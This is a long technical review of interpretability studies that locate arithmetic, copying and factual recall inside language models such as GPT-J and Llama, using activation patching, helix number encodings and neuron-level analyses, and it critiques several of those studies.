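- **Tokens.** The prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens and differ in exactly one. The answers should be single tokens too. Some models write 20 as a 2 followed by a 0, so the probability of "2" includes the case in which the model is about to write 20. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, solve this by measuring the probability of the whole answer followed by a line break, which makes 2 and 20 separate outcomes.
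- **Positions.** The animal is the second word of the story and the number is the fourth. The recall pair therefore has two more positions that can contribute to the total effect. We can add up the effects at these positions to see how much they change the shares.
- **Accuracy.** We should keep only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. This also excludes a model that guesses the same number of legs for every animal, because it can't be right about both the spider and the ant. The model should also be about equally confident on all three routes.
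- **Other routes to the answer.** In the adding and recall prompts, neither 8 nor 6 may appear anywhere, including in any solved examples. The model might copy it: in Liu's test with altered reasoning, two of the three small models gave the wrong last number with a probability of more than 0.9. The numbers in the recall story must not add up to 8 or 6 either. Here they add up to 5.

Some differences remain even in this set. The model has to know that pears and apples are fruits before it can add them, so the adding question involves a little recall. The recall pair has to change the animal because the story has no relevant number to change. The small answers are a bigger problem. Well-known numerical facts mostly have small answers, so matching the answers requires small sums, which a model could have memorized. A researcher could reduce this risk by using the small set for all three routes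 and a second set with larger numbers for adding and copying alone.

### A test case: recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, show what can go wrong when tasks differ in many ways. They compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts and classified 583 attention heads, 74% of the total, as specialized: 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models. But the experimental setup names only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for all the analysis, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. It's safest to treat the findings as results for one model.

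A typical recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" Many of the reasoning prompts are puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. In one, the model is given seven sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The puzzle requires reasoning, but it is also much longer than the question about France, contains a rare language, is laid out as a table and needs a different kind of answer. A head that responds to any of these other differences will also behave differently in the two tasks.

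Fartale and colleagues measured, among other things, how widely each head spreads its attention from the last token. A long prompt gives a head many more tokens to attend to, so this measure could differ in most heads even if none of them were involved in reasoning. The statistical test checks only whether the values for the two groups of prompts differ. Fartale and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests and checked that the classifications held up when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data. These precautions protect against chance differences but not against the effect of prompt length, because the puzzles are longer in every part of the data.

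To match the tasks better, Fartale and colleagues also generated pairs of prompts from the same facts. The reasoning counterpart to the question about France's capital states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. They describe the prompts as balanced in length, but this reasoning prompt has 17 words and the recall question has six. More importantly, the reasoning prompt already contains the answer, "Europe". A model could copy it, or recall that Paris is in Europe without using the premises. The comparison may therefore partly be between recalling and copying, or even between recalling two different facts.

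The layer results don't clearly support the claimed division either. According to the abstract, early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. But cross-validation consistently classified only layers 1, 2 and 18 (out of 28) as specialized for reasoning, and it classified two deeper layers, 19 and 25, as specialized for recall.

The best evidence in the study comes from disabling components. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Disabling the same number of random components lowered both by about 2%. This shows that the two groups of components matter for different prompts, which a difference in activity alone could not establish. But if Fartale and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 30 questions per task, each of the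 larger drops is only four or five questions. Disabling components that a model needs to read long prompts or unfamiliar languages would also produce this pattern, since the model would do worse on the puzzles but still answer the question about France.

A simple control would show how many of the 583 heads were labeled because of such differences. We could run the same analysis on two sets of recall prompts, one short and one long. The long prompts could, for example, include irrelevant facts about other countries before the question about France. Both sets would require the same recall, so any head labeled as specialized would be responding to the length or the added text. If the analysis again picked out several hundred heads, most of the original labels would be weak evidence about reasoning.

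## What did the direct three-way comparison find?

Stolfo and colleagues presented their study in December 2023 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. At the time, they knew of no earlier attempt to trace the mathematical abilities of language models to internal components, so they started with arithmetic alone. They then studied copying and factual recall to check whether the components they had found were specific to calculating.

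On arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, patching had large effects in the following places:

- the first-layer MLP at each of the two operands
- the attention blocks at the last token in layers 11 to 18, above all in layer 13
- the MLPs at the last token in the middle and late layers, above all in layers 19 and 20

The operands are the only words that differ between the two prompts, so an effect there was inevitable. The effects at the last token are more informative. That token is the same in both prompts, so any difference at its position must have arrived through attention. Most of the attention layers with large effects come before layers 19 and 20, which fits the idea that attention first brings the operands together and the MLPs then use them. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each showed the same peak around layer 19.

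The results were similar when the operation changed instead of the operands. Patching had large effects in early MLPs near the start of the prompt and in the attention blocks and MLPs at the last token. The late last-token MLPs had a relative importance of 31.4%, compared with 40.2% when the operands changed.

### Different operands, same result

These locations don't yet show what the late MLPs contribute. Changing the operands usually changes the result too, so a component could have a large effect because it carries information about either. The fixed-result control is meant to separate the two by using sums with the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18, which both equal 32. Suppose we give the model 14 plus 18 and overwrite one component with its value from 25 plus 7. If that component carries only the first operand, the problem becomes 25 plus 18, which equals 43, so the probability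 of 32 should fall.

| What the overwritten component carries | The problem after patching | Expected effect on the answer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The first operand | 25 + 18 = 43 | Less likely |
| The second operand | 14 + 7 = 21 | Less likely |
| Both operands | 25 + 7 = 32 | No change |
| The result | 32 | No change |

In a real patch, the vector for "14" stays in the residual stream and the first-layer MLP only adds to it, so the model may end up with a blend of 14 and 25. That blend is still enough to disturb the answer.

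Stolfo and colleagues found that the first-layer MLPs at the operands still had large effects in this control. The effects of the attention blocks at the last token hardly changed, and layer 13 still had the strongest. But the relative importance of the late MLPs at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. They concluded that attention carries information about the operands to the last token, and that the MLPs around layer 20 add information about the result.

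Some of this drop may come from the formula for the indirect effect, which squares the change in probability when both answers are the same. But squaring can't explain why the order of the late MLPs also changed, because it can't turn the smaller of two effects into the larger one. The largest effects were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when they were the same. So the earlier layers seem to be more involved with the operands and the later ones with the result.

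The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the control. A component that carried both operands would leave the 32 unchanged, just like one that carried the result. Changing the operation but not the operands helps tell these apart, because a component that carried only the operands should then have no effect. The late last-token MLPs had a large effect. They could still carry both the operands and the operation, but this is unlikely for any single MLP, because attention brings in information about the operands over several layers and patching one MLP leaves that information in place.

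GPT-J's mistakes provide further evidence. When both sums had the same answer, patching the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 was more likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, while patching layers 14 to 17 was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. If GPT-J can solve 25 plus 7 but not 14 plus 18, patching layer 19's output from the first problem into the second apparently supplies the answer, 32. Patching layer 15's output apparently supplies operands that don't fit the rest of the second problem.

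### Other models and harder problems

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiments on Pythia 2.8B (2.8 billion weights), LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. The table shows the relative importance of the late last-token MLPs in each case.

| Model and prompts | Accuracy | Results differ | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
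| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

With two operands, the share falls to less than a quarter of its original size in every row when the results are the same, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to GPT-J. The share doesn't measure skill, though, since Pythia has the highest share in the table but the lowest accuracy on two-operand problems. The figures for LLaMA and Goat also come from easier problems. Both models write each digit as a separate token, so Stolfo and colleagues used only problems with single-digit answers, many of which a model could have memorized.

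The problems with three operands were much harder. One template asks for "the difference between n₁ and the ratio between n₂ and n₃". Pythia could answer almost none of them, so Stolfo and colleagues trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 1,000 examples for each of 29 combinations of operations. Accuracy on new problems rose from 0.9% to 39.7%. Before fine-tuning, patching had a notable effect only in early layers at the operands and in the last layer at the last token. Afterwards, patching the middle and late MLPs at the last token also had an effect, and the late last-token MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

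This is some of the best evidence in the study, because only the training changed while the model and the type of prompt stayed the same. If the late MLPs mattered only because of how the questions are worded, they should have mattered before fine-tuning too.

But their share also doubled in the fixed-result control, from 6.7% to 13.6%, so they didn't only gain information about the final result. One possible reason is that these problems have an intermediate result. For example, 20 − 12/4 and 22 − 10/2 both equal 17, but the model has to subtract 3 in the first and 5 in the second. An MLP that helped compute the 3 or the 5 would still have an effect when the final results are the same.

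### Copying and recalling in GPT-J

For copying, patching had its largest effect at the noun in the question, such as "pears" in "How many pears does Paul have?" It had a smaller effect at the last token in layers 14 to 20, where patching GPT-J also had large effects on arithmetic. But the late last-token MLPs had a relative importance of 8.7% for copying, less than a quarter of their share for arithmetic. If they mainly helped produce numbers of any kind, the two shares should be much closer.

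An objection raised in the previous section is that the two prompts in a copying pair differ only in what the question asks for, while those in an arithmetic pair contain different numbers. The experiment with changed operations largely answers this objection. Changing "sum" to "product" changes only the instruction and keeps the numbers the same, much like changing "pears" to "apples" in a copying prompt. The share of the late last-token MLPs was still 31.4%, more than three and a half times the share for copying. The difference between the kinds of pairs may therefore explain some of the gap between 40.2% for arithmetic and 8.7% for copying, but probably not most of it.

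For facts, the largest effects were in early layers at the subject of the sentence, for example at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of". The late last-token MLPs had a relative importance of 4.2%. Stolfo and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research suggesting that models store and retrieve facts in early MLPs at the subject. However, the subject is the only part of the prompt that changes, so an early MLP there would have a large effect whether it retrieved "France" or only helped to represent "Paris" before a later component retrieved the country. The low share at the last token is therefore good evidence that recall differs from arithmetic in GPT-J, but the large effect at the subject is weaker evidence about where the model retrieves the fact.

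We can't conclude much from the difference between 8.7% and 4.2%, because names that take up several tokens lower the share for facts, and the shares were published without margins of error.

### Do the tasks depend on the same neurons?

An MLP could be active in two tasks and still do something different in each. Stolfo and colleagues therefore examined the neurons of the layer 19 MLP at the last token, which had the largest effect of the late last-token MLPs in all three tasks. They patched each of its 4,096 neurons separately, ranked the neurons by average effect on each task, and counted how many neurons two tasks shared in their top 400.

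| Tasks | Shared neurons among the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and copying | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

Arithmetic and copying both produce numbers, but as Stolfo and colleagues emphasize, they overlap much less than the two forms of arithmetic do. Arithmetic and copying still overlap much more than they would by chance. To see how much more, we need to know how far the overlap between two random rankings would typically stray from 9.8%.

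If we pick 400 of 4,096 neurons at random, and then do so again, the expected number in both sets is 400 × 400/4,096, or about 39. The number varies from one draw to the next with a variance of

400 × (400/4,096) × (3,696/4,096) × (3,696/4,095) ≈ 31.8

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 5.6 neurons, or 1.4 percentage points. Arithmetic and copying overlap by 22 to 23%, or about 88 to 92 neurons. This is roughly nine standard deviations above chance, so they clearly share neurons in this layer. The two forms of arithmetic share about 200 neurons, 161 more than chance predicts. Arithmetic and copying share about 50 more than chance predicts, roughly a third of that excess.

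It is less clear what the neurons shared by arithmetic and copying do. They may help produce a number as the answer, which both tasks require. The overlap is about the same whether the arithmetic prompts use digits or words, though a neuron that only made the token "7" more likely would help with one and not the other. The shared neurons may therefore represent numbers in a more general way. The two forms of arithmetic share half of their top neurons even though their answers use different tokens, which is a good reason to think they have more in common than the step of writing the answer.

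The overlap between arithmetic and facts is exactly what chance would predict. This may be because arithmetic and recall depend on different neurons. Or the late MLPs may matter so little for recall that the ranking for facts is mostly noise, and a noisy ranking would overlap with any other by about 9.8%. We could test this by splitting the factual prompts in half and ranking the neurons separately for each half. If the two rankings agreed closely, the difference from arithmetic would be real. Stolfo and colleagues don't report such a test, but they caution that the overlap ignores how large the effects are.

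Stolfo and colleagues also use the word "neuron" in an unusual way, to mean one of the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP's output. It usually means one of the units between an MLP's two matrices, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. Every output dimension is a weighted sum over all these units, so two tasks could use completely different units and still have their largest effects in the same output dimensions. The overlaps therefore show which output dimensions affect the answer, but not which units produced that effect.

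The study is strong evidence that, in GPT-J, late MLPs at the last token matter more for arithmetic than for copying or recall. It doesn't show that this holds for language models in general. The arithmetic result held in four models, but Stolfo and colleagues report the contrast with copying and recall only for GPT-J, which dates from 2021. They also patched each attention block as a whole, so, as they acknowledge, the study doesn't show which individual heads move the operands or whether the same heads copy numbers.

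### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Akter, Shahriar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interpretation of Large Language Models*, appear to have repeated the comparison. They use the original study's four models and measures, and add powers and roots to the four basic operations. For GPT-J, they report that the late last-token MLPs have a relative importance of 26.5% for arithmetic, 5.1% for number retrieval and 3.3% for facts, the same order as in the original study.

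Unfortunately, this is not convincing as a replication. The design, the structure and much of the wording closely follow Stolfo and colleagues, who don't appear among the 32 references, so the study can hardly count as independent. Its examples also contradict its own design:

- For the fixed-result control, it pairs the fourth root of 256 with 2 to the power of 5. The answers are 4 and 32.
- To change the operation but not the operands, it pairs the fourth root of 256 with 4 to the power of 4, which changes 256 to 4.
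- Its number retrieval prompt asks the model to "compute" a value, and the description says that the model has to apply arithmetic. This would not be a copying task.

The paper also describes separate modules for powers and roots, which ordinary GPT-J, Pythia and LLaMA models don't have. It explains how to compare the top 400 neurons but doesn't report the overlaps. The reported shares might still come from sound experiments, but they add little to the evidence from 2023 because the paper doesn't make clear what the model was asked to do.

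No published study seems to repeat all three tasks with the same measure on a newer model, but several have confirmed parts of the arithmetic result. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds that Llama3-8B also uses its first MLP in arithmetic, together with neurons in its middle and late layers. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) examines individual attention heads, which Stolfo and colleagues had left out. In LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, were important for calculating, and they passed information to later MLPs.

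In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) made a newer comparison, similar to the one between digits and words. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked neurons (here, the units between the two matrices) with the same formula for the indirect effect. In each model, a small set of neurons in late layers was important in all three formats.

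Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, doing this with about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors, while using the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They take this to mean that the model uses the same neurons in every format but sometimes activates them wrongly. However, the copied activations may simply have contained an answer that the model had already worked out in the successful run. Either way, late neurons carry information about the result even when the calculation is part of a story. This makes it less likely that copying gave a low share in GPT-J just because the copying prompt, about Paul's pears and apples, is also a story. But Naganna and colleagues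 didn't test copying or facts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the closest test on newer models. Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, two tasks that require retrieving information from the prompt, and two sets of science questions. For each prompt, they used a fast approximation of patching to find the most important 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. They then set a circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

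On average, performance on a task fell about as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the approximation. With circuits built from individual MLP neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. This fits the neuron comparison in GPT-J, where the layer 19 MLP affected all three tasks but its most important neurons differed between them. So finding that an MLP block is important for a sum doesn't show that the block is specialized for sums.

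Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and MLP blocks that belonged to one task's circuit and not to the other's, using a stricter definition in which a component had to be important for every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on sums and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, by contrast, removing a task's exclusive components did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more.

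So in models several years newer than GPT-J, addition seems to depend on some components that other tasks need much less. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) similarly finds that arithmetic and purely linguistic tasks generally have separate circuits. But neither study compares computing a number with copying or recalling one. In Li and Subramani's retrieval tasks, the answer is a name or a colour, and the science questions can require reasoning as well as memory. We still don't know how large the gap, 40.2% versus 8.7%, would be in a current model.

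## What do the late MLPs do when a model calculates?

Patching locates arithmetic in the late MLPs at the last token, but it doesn't show what these MLPs do with the operands. Later studies mostly agree on roughly how a model computes a sum such as "36 + 59 =". The first layers turn the tokens "36" and "59" into vectors that encode their values. Attention in the middle layers brings information about both numbers to the last token, the equals sign. The MLPs at that position combine the information until the residual stream encodes 95, and the last layers give the token "95" the highest logit.

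Researchers agree less about how the MLPs get from 36 and 59 to 95. They have described this step as a rotation, as many small rules acting together, as a separate calculation for each digit, and as an estimate of the answer's size combined with its last digit.

### How a model encodes 36

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. After GPT-J's first layer, one part of a number's vector grows roughly in a straight line with the number, while other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, which suits decimal numbers, and described the whole as a generalized helix:

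helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The nine values in the bracket are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix C spreads them over the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On a dial with ten positions, the hand points to 6 for the number 36 and to 9 for 59. On a dial with two positions, the hand shows whether the number is even or odd.

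Having several dials helps a model tell nearby numbers apart. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the dial with 100 positions, so a small error could make the model mistake one for the other. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten positions and opposite each other on the dial with two.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first operand in a sum and patched in a vector for the original operand. Patching in the model's own vector raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. A vector calculated from the nine helix values raised it by up to 7.21, and one built from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, a strong general-purpose alternative, raised it by up to 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing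 the whole vector.

This is good evidence that GPT-J adds with the helix. But the helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose alternative. Numbers may therefore have additional structure that matters for other operations.

The periodic pattern is also common outside these three models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the initial number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. They also built probes from sine waves to read numbers in ordinary text, including medical and cooking text. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, so the pattern isn't limited to artificial sums.

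But some models may rely less on periodic directions. *Beyond the Readout* looked for the directions near the end of the model that control the answer to a sum. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 most periodic directions recovered 84% of the effect of a full intervention, but in Gemma 4 12B only 23%. The tokenizer may explain part of the difference, because Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama3.1-8B writes 95 as a single token.

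### How the operands reach the last token

Only a few attention heads move most of the information to the last token. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads at that token, they got 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, where each important head copies information from a single position, either an operand or the operator.

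The operands have to reach the last token early enough for the remaining MLPs to use them. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found when they arrive in Llama3-8B by patching attention blocks at the last token. *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied longer expressions in Qwen2.5-14B and found that the MLPs at the operand positions stop affecting the answer after about layer 30. From then on, the calculation depends on what has already reached the last token. The table combines these results with those for GPT-J and those for GPT-NeoX-20B from *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026).

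| Model | Number of layers | Operands reach the last token | Result appears there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | Layers 9–14 | Layers 14–18 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | Layers 15–16 | Layers 16–19 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Layers 12–19 | Layers 26–40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Around layer 30 | From about layer 31 |

The studies detected the result in different ways, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Still, the order is the same in all four models, and the operands arrive between a quarter and two thirds of the way through.

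*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. According to its subtitle, models solve mental arithmetic at the last token with information from other tokens. In Naganna and colleagues' summary, the study found that a sparse set of attention connections brings the operands of a plain sum to the last token. These connections were not enough for word problems and program code, probably because the model needs other components to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them.

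The MLPs at the last token can also calculate in stages. For an expression such as 3 + (6 − 2), Li and colleagues could read both the intermediate result, 4, and the final result, 7, from the activations at the last token, but not from those at the operands. For some kinds of expressions, the intermediate result became harder to read as the final result became easier to read, so the later MLPs were apparently turning one into the other. This supports the idea that late MLPs in the fine-tuned Pythia model helped calculate intermediate results.

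### When the answer becomes readable

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann gave the model prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". After every attention block and every MLP, they used early decoding, which converts the residual stream into token probabilities, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

GPT-NeoX-20B appears to identify the kind of task many layers before it produces the answer. The probability of number tokens rises sharply around layer 9, but these numbers are mostly unrelated to the correct result. For sums with numbers up to 99, the correct result appears as early as layer 26 and becomes the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For sums with larger numbers, it becomes a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability jumps again in the last layer.

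The first operand was the top prediction after at least one attention block in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%, but neither was ever among the top predictions after an MLP. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann conclude that attention brings in the operands and the MLPs combine them. They report no such split in GPT-2 XL, an older model that can't solve these sums.

That comparison can't show that dividing the work makes a model better at arithmetic, because GPT-NeoX-20B is also more than ten times as large and had different training data. The fine-tuning experiment with Pythia is stronger evidence, since it used a single model.

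Attention may also do some of the calculating. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) concludes that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out properties such as whether it is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that this analysis concerned a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, with only preliminary results for larger models. The conclusion may not hold for GPT-J, where patching at the last token showed that MLPs had much more direct influence on the answer than attention did.

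Early decoding can also miss information that the model is already using. In GPT-NeoX-20B, it doesn't reliably produce the token "+" until layer 37, but the operation already affects the answer at layer 14. When Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann replaced the attention output at that layer with its value from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 percentage points.

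The same problem affects their finding that the model usually makes only one operand readable. They suggest that the model treats this operand as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. Alternatively, both operands may be present at the last token, with one in a form that early decoding can't turn back into a number.

### Adding by rotation

We can add two numbers on a dial by adding their angles. The table shows where the hands point for 36, 59 and their sum.

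| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add this way, using a method that earlier research on small networks called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 (counting from 0), bring the helices for 36 and 59 to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for 95. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of "95".

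The trigonometry shows why this would require MLPs. Attention adds vectors together, which is enough for the straight-line part of the helix, where 36 and 59 make 95. It doesn't work on the dials. If we add the arrows for 6 and 9 on the dial with ten positions, the new arrow points halfway between them, at 7.5, when it should point at 5. To get the right angle, the model needs products of the original values:

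cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

An MLP can approximate such products with its nonlinear function.

The proposed layers also fit the fixed-result control in GPT-J, where the late MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 14 to 18, though the two studies may number the layers slightly differently. We would expect this if the proposed layers turn operands into a result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence comes from the residual stream at the last token. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum described it better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions. This shows that the model produces a helix for 95, but the MLPs could have arrived at 95 by some other method and then encoded it in the model's usual format for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the outputs of important MLPs and the inputs to single neurons in terms of helices. This adds detail,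 but a neuron that follows a periodic pattern could be part of a rotation or of a collection of simpler rules.

### Adding with many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on arithmetic. Each neuron, a unit between an MLP's two matrices, responds to some pattern and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

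Many of these patterns are easy to describe. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. For 36 + 59, three hypothetical neurons could respond to results in the nineties, multiples of 5 and odd results. Each would raise the logits of many numbers, but 95 is the only number whose logit all three would raise.

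An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. A 60% match was enough, so many neurons may follow their pattern only loosely. Researchers also chose the list of patterns by looking at neurons, so they could easily have missed patterns that people wouldn't recognize.

The removal experiments are more convincing. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that fit the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. They then took individual sums and removed neurons of several matching types at once. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of neurons that didn't match the sum reduced accuracy much less.

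This works only if the rules accurately describe what the neurons do. A neuron's label, based on its responses to many sums, predicted which sums the model would get wrong without that neuron.

### Digits and sizes

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues give a different account, in which separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. They identified each group by finding the neurons that vary with the digits in one position. Then they swapped the activations of one group between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group's activations from the second sum replace those from the first, the model should answer 573.

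In Llama3-8B, the model's answer changed in exactly this way in 51% of the additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the swap did change the probabilities, it mostly affected the intended digit. This supports the idea that each digit has a separate group, but the low rates in the larger model mean that the groups don't fully control their digits.

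The main experiments also avoided sums with carries. In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the tens digit rises from 8 to 9. To test whether the units group also produces the carry, Baeumel and colleagues inserted the units group from 347 + 415, which has a carry, into 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. So the units group supplied its digit without the carry, and the study doesn't show which components add the carry.

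A model could avoid an explicit carry by estimating the size of the whole answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One path estimates the size of the sum and the other determines its last digit. According to Anthropic, the paper's method first locates interpretable concepts in the model, called features, and then links them into circuits. One feature acts like an entry in an addition table. It is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes outputs ending in 5.

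For 36 + 59, the two paths can be quite imprecise and still give the right answer. Answers ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95, so the model doesn't need to compute the carry from 6 + 9.

Models that write one digit at a time have a different task, since they need only the first digit of the answer to begin. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units before the model started its three-digit answer. *Beyond the Readout* reports a similar result for two-digit answers in Gemma 4 12B. Changing part of the model's internal state didn't change the first digit but redirected the second in 77.6% of cases. Both results fit a model that prepares one digit beyond the one it is about to write, but they don't show whether it has already calculated every digit of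 a longer answer.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from looking at different levels. The helix describes how activations encode a number, the small rules describe what single neurons respond to, and the digit groups and paths describe larger sets of components. All four accounts contain something that can establish the same two facts about 95:

| Account | The answer ends in 5 | The answer is in the nineties |
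|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Dial with ten positions | Straight line and dial with 100 positions |
| Small rules | Neurons for remainders | Neurons for ranges |
| Digit by digit | Units group | Tens group, plus the carry |
| Two paths | Last-digit path | Size path |

Baeumel and colleagues found some direct support for this overlap. For each digit position, they looked at the group of 20 neurons in each layer that best distinguished the digits. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They describe this check as small and exploratory, but its result is what we would expect if many of the rules were parts of digit calculations.

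Researchers still disagree about whether the model has a general method. A rotation works the same way for any two numbers, while a set of separate rules can miss some sums. In principle, a complete set of neurons for remainders could carry out a rotation, because together they would cover every position on a dial. But the coverage seems uneven in Llama3-8B, where *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that some neurons don't respond to sums that fit their rule. When the model answered wrongly, there were more matching neurons than usual, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

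An imprecise rotation could also produce errors, and GPT-J gets only 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right. The accounts are compatible if the neurons together carry out an approximate rotation that works better for some numbers than for others, which seems the most likely reading for the models in these studies. If so, these models calculate with a method that is more general than a list of stored sums but less reliable than the addition taught in school.

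Estimates of how many neurons take part also differ. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 1.5% of the neurons in a layer were needed, whereas in *Modular Arithmetic* about 60% on average belonged to one of the digit groups. This is probably because the studies selected neurons differently. The smaller figure counts neurons with a large effect on the answer, while the larger one includes every neuron whose activity varies clearly with a digit, even if it hardly affects the answer.

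A separate group for the tens is harder to reconcile with just two paths. If a model had only an estimate of size and a last digit, we wouldn't expect to be able to change the tens without changing the hundreds or units. But Baeumel and colleagues studied Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, while Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models may use different methods, and only a comparison on the same model could settle this.

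### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If the late MLPs calculate, they should do the same work however the prompt presents the problem. As evidence for this, Naganna and colleagues found late neurons that matter for symbols, word problems and Python code. In each model, a probe for the answer also first reached 50% accuracy at the same layer for all three formats: layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B.

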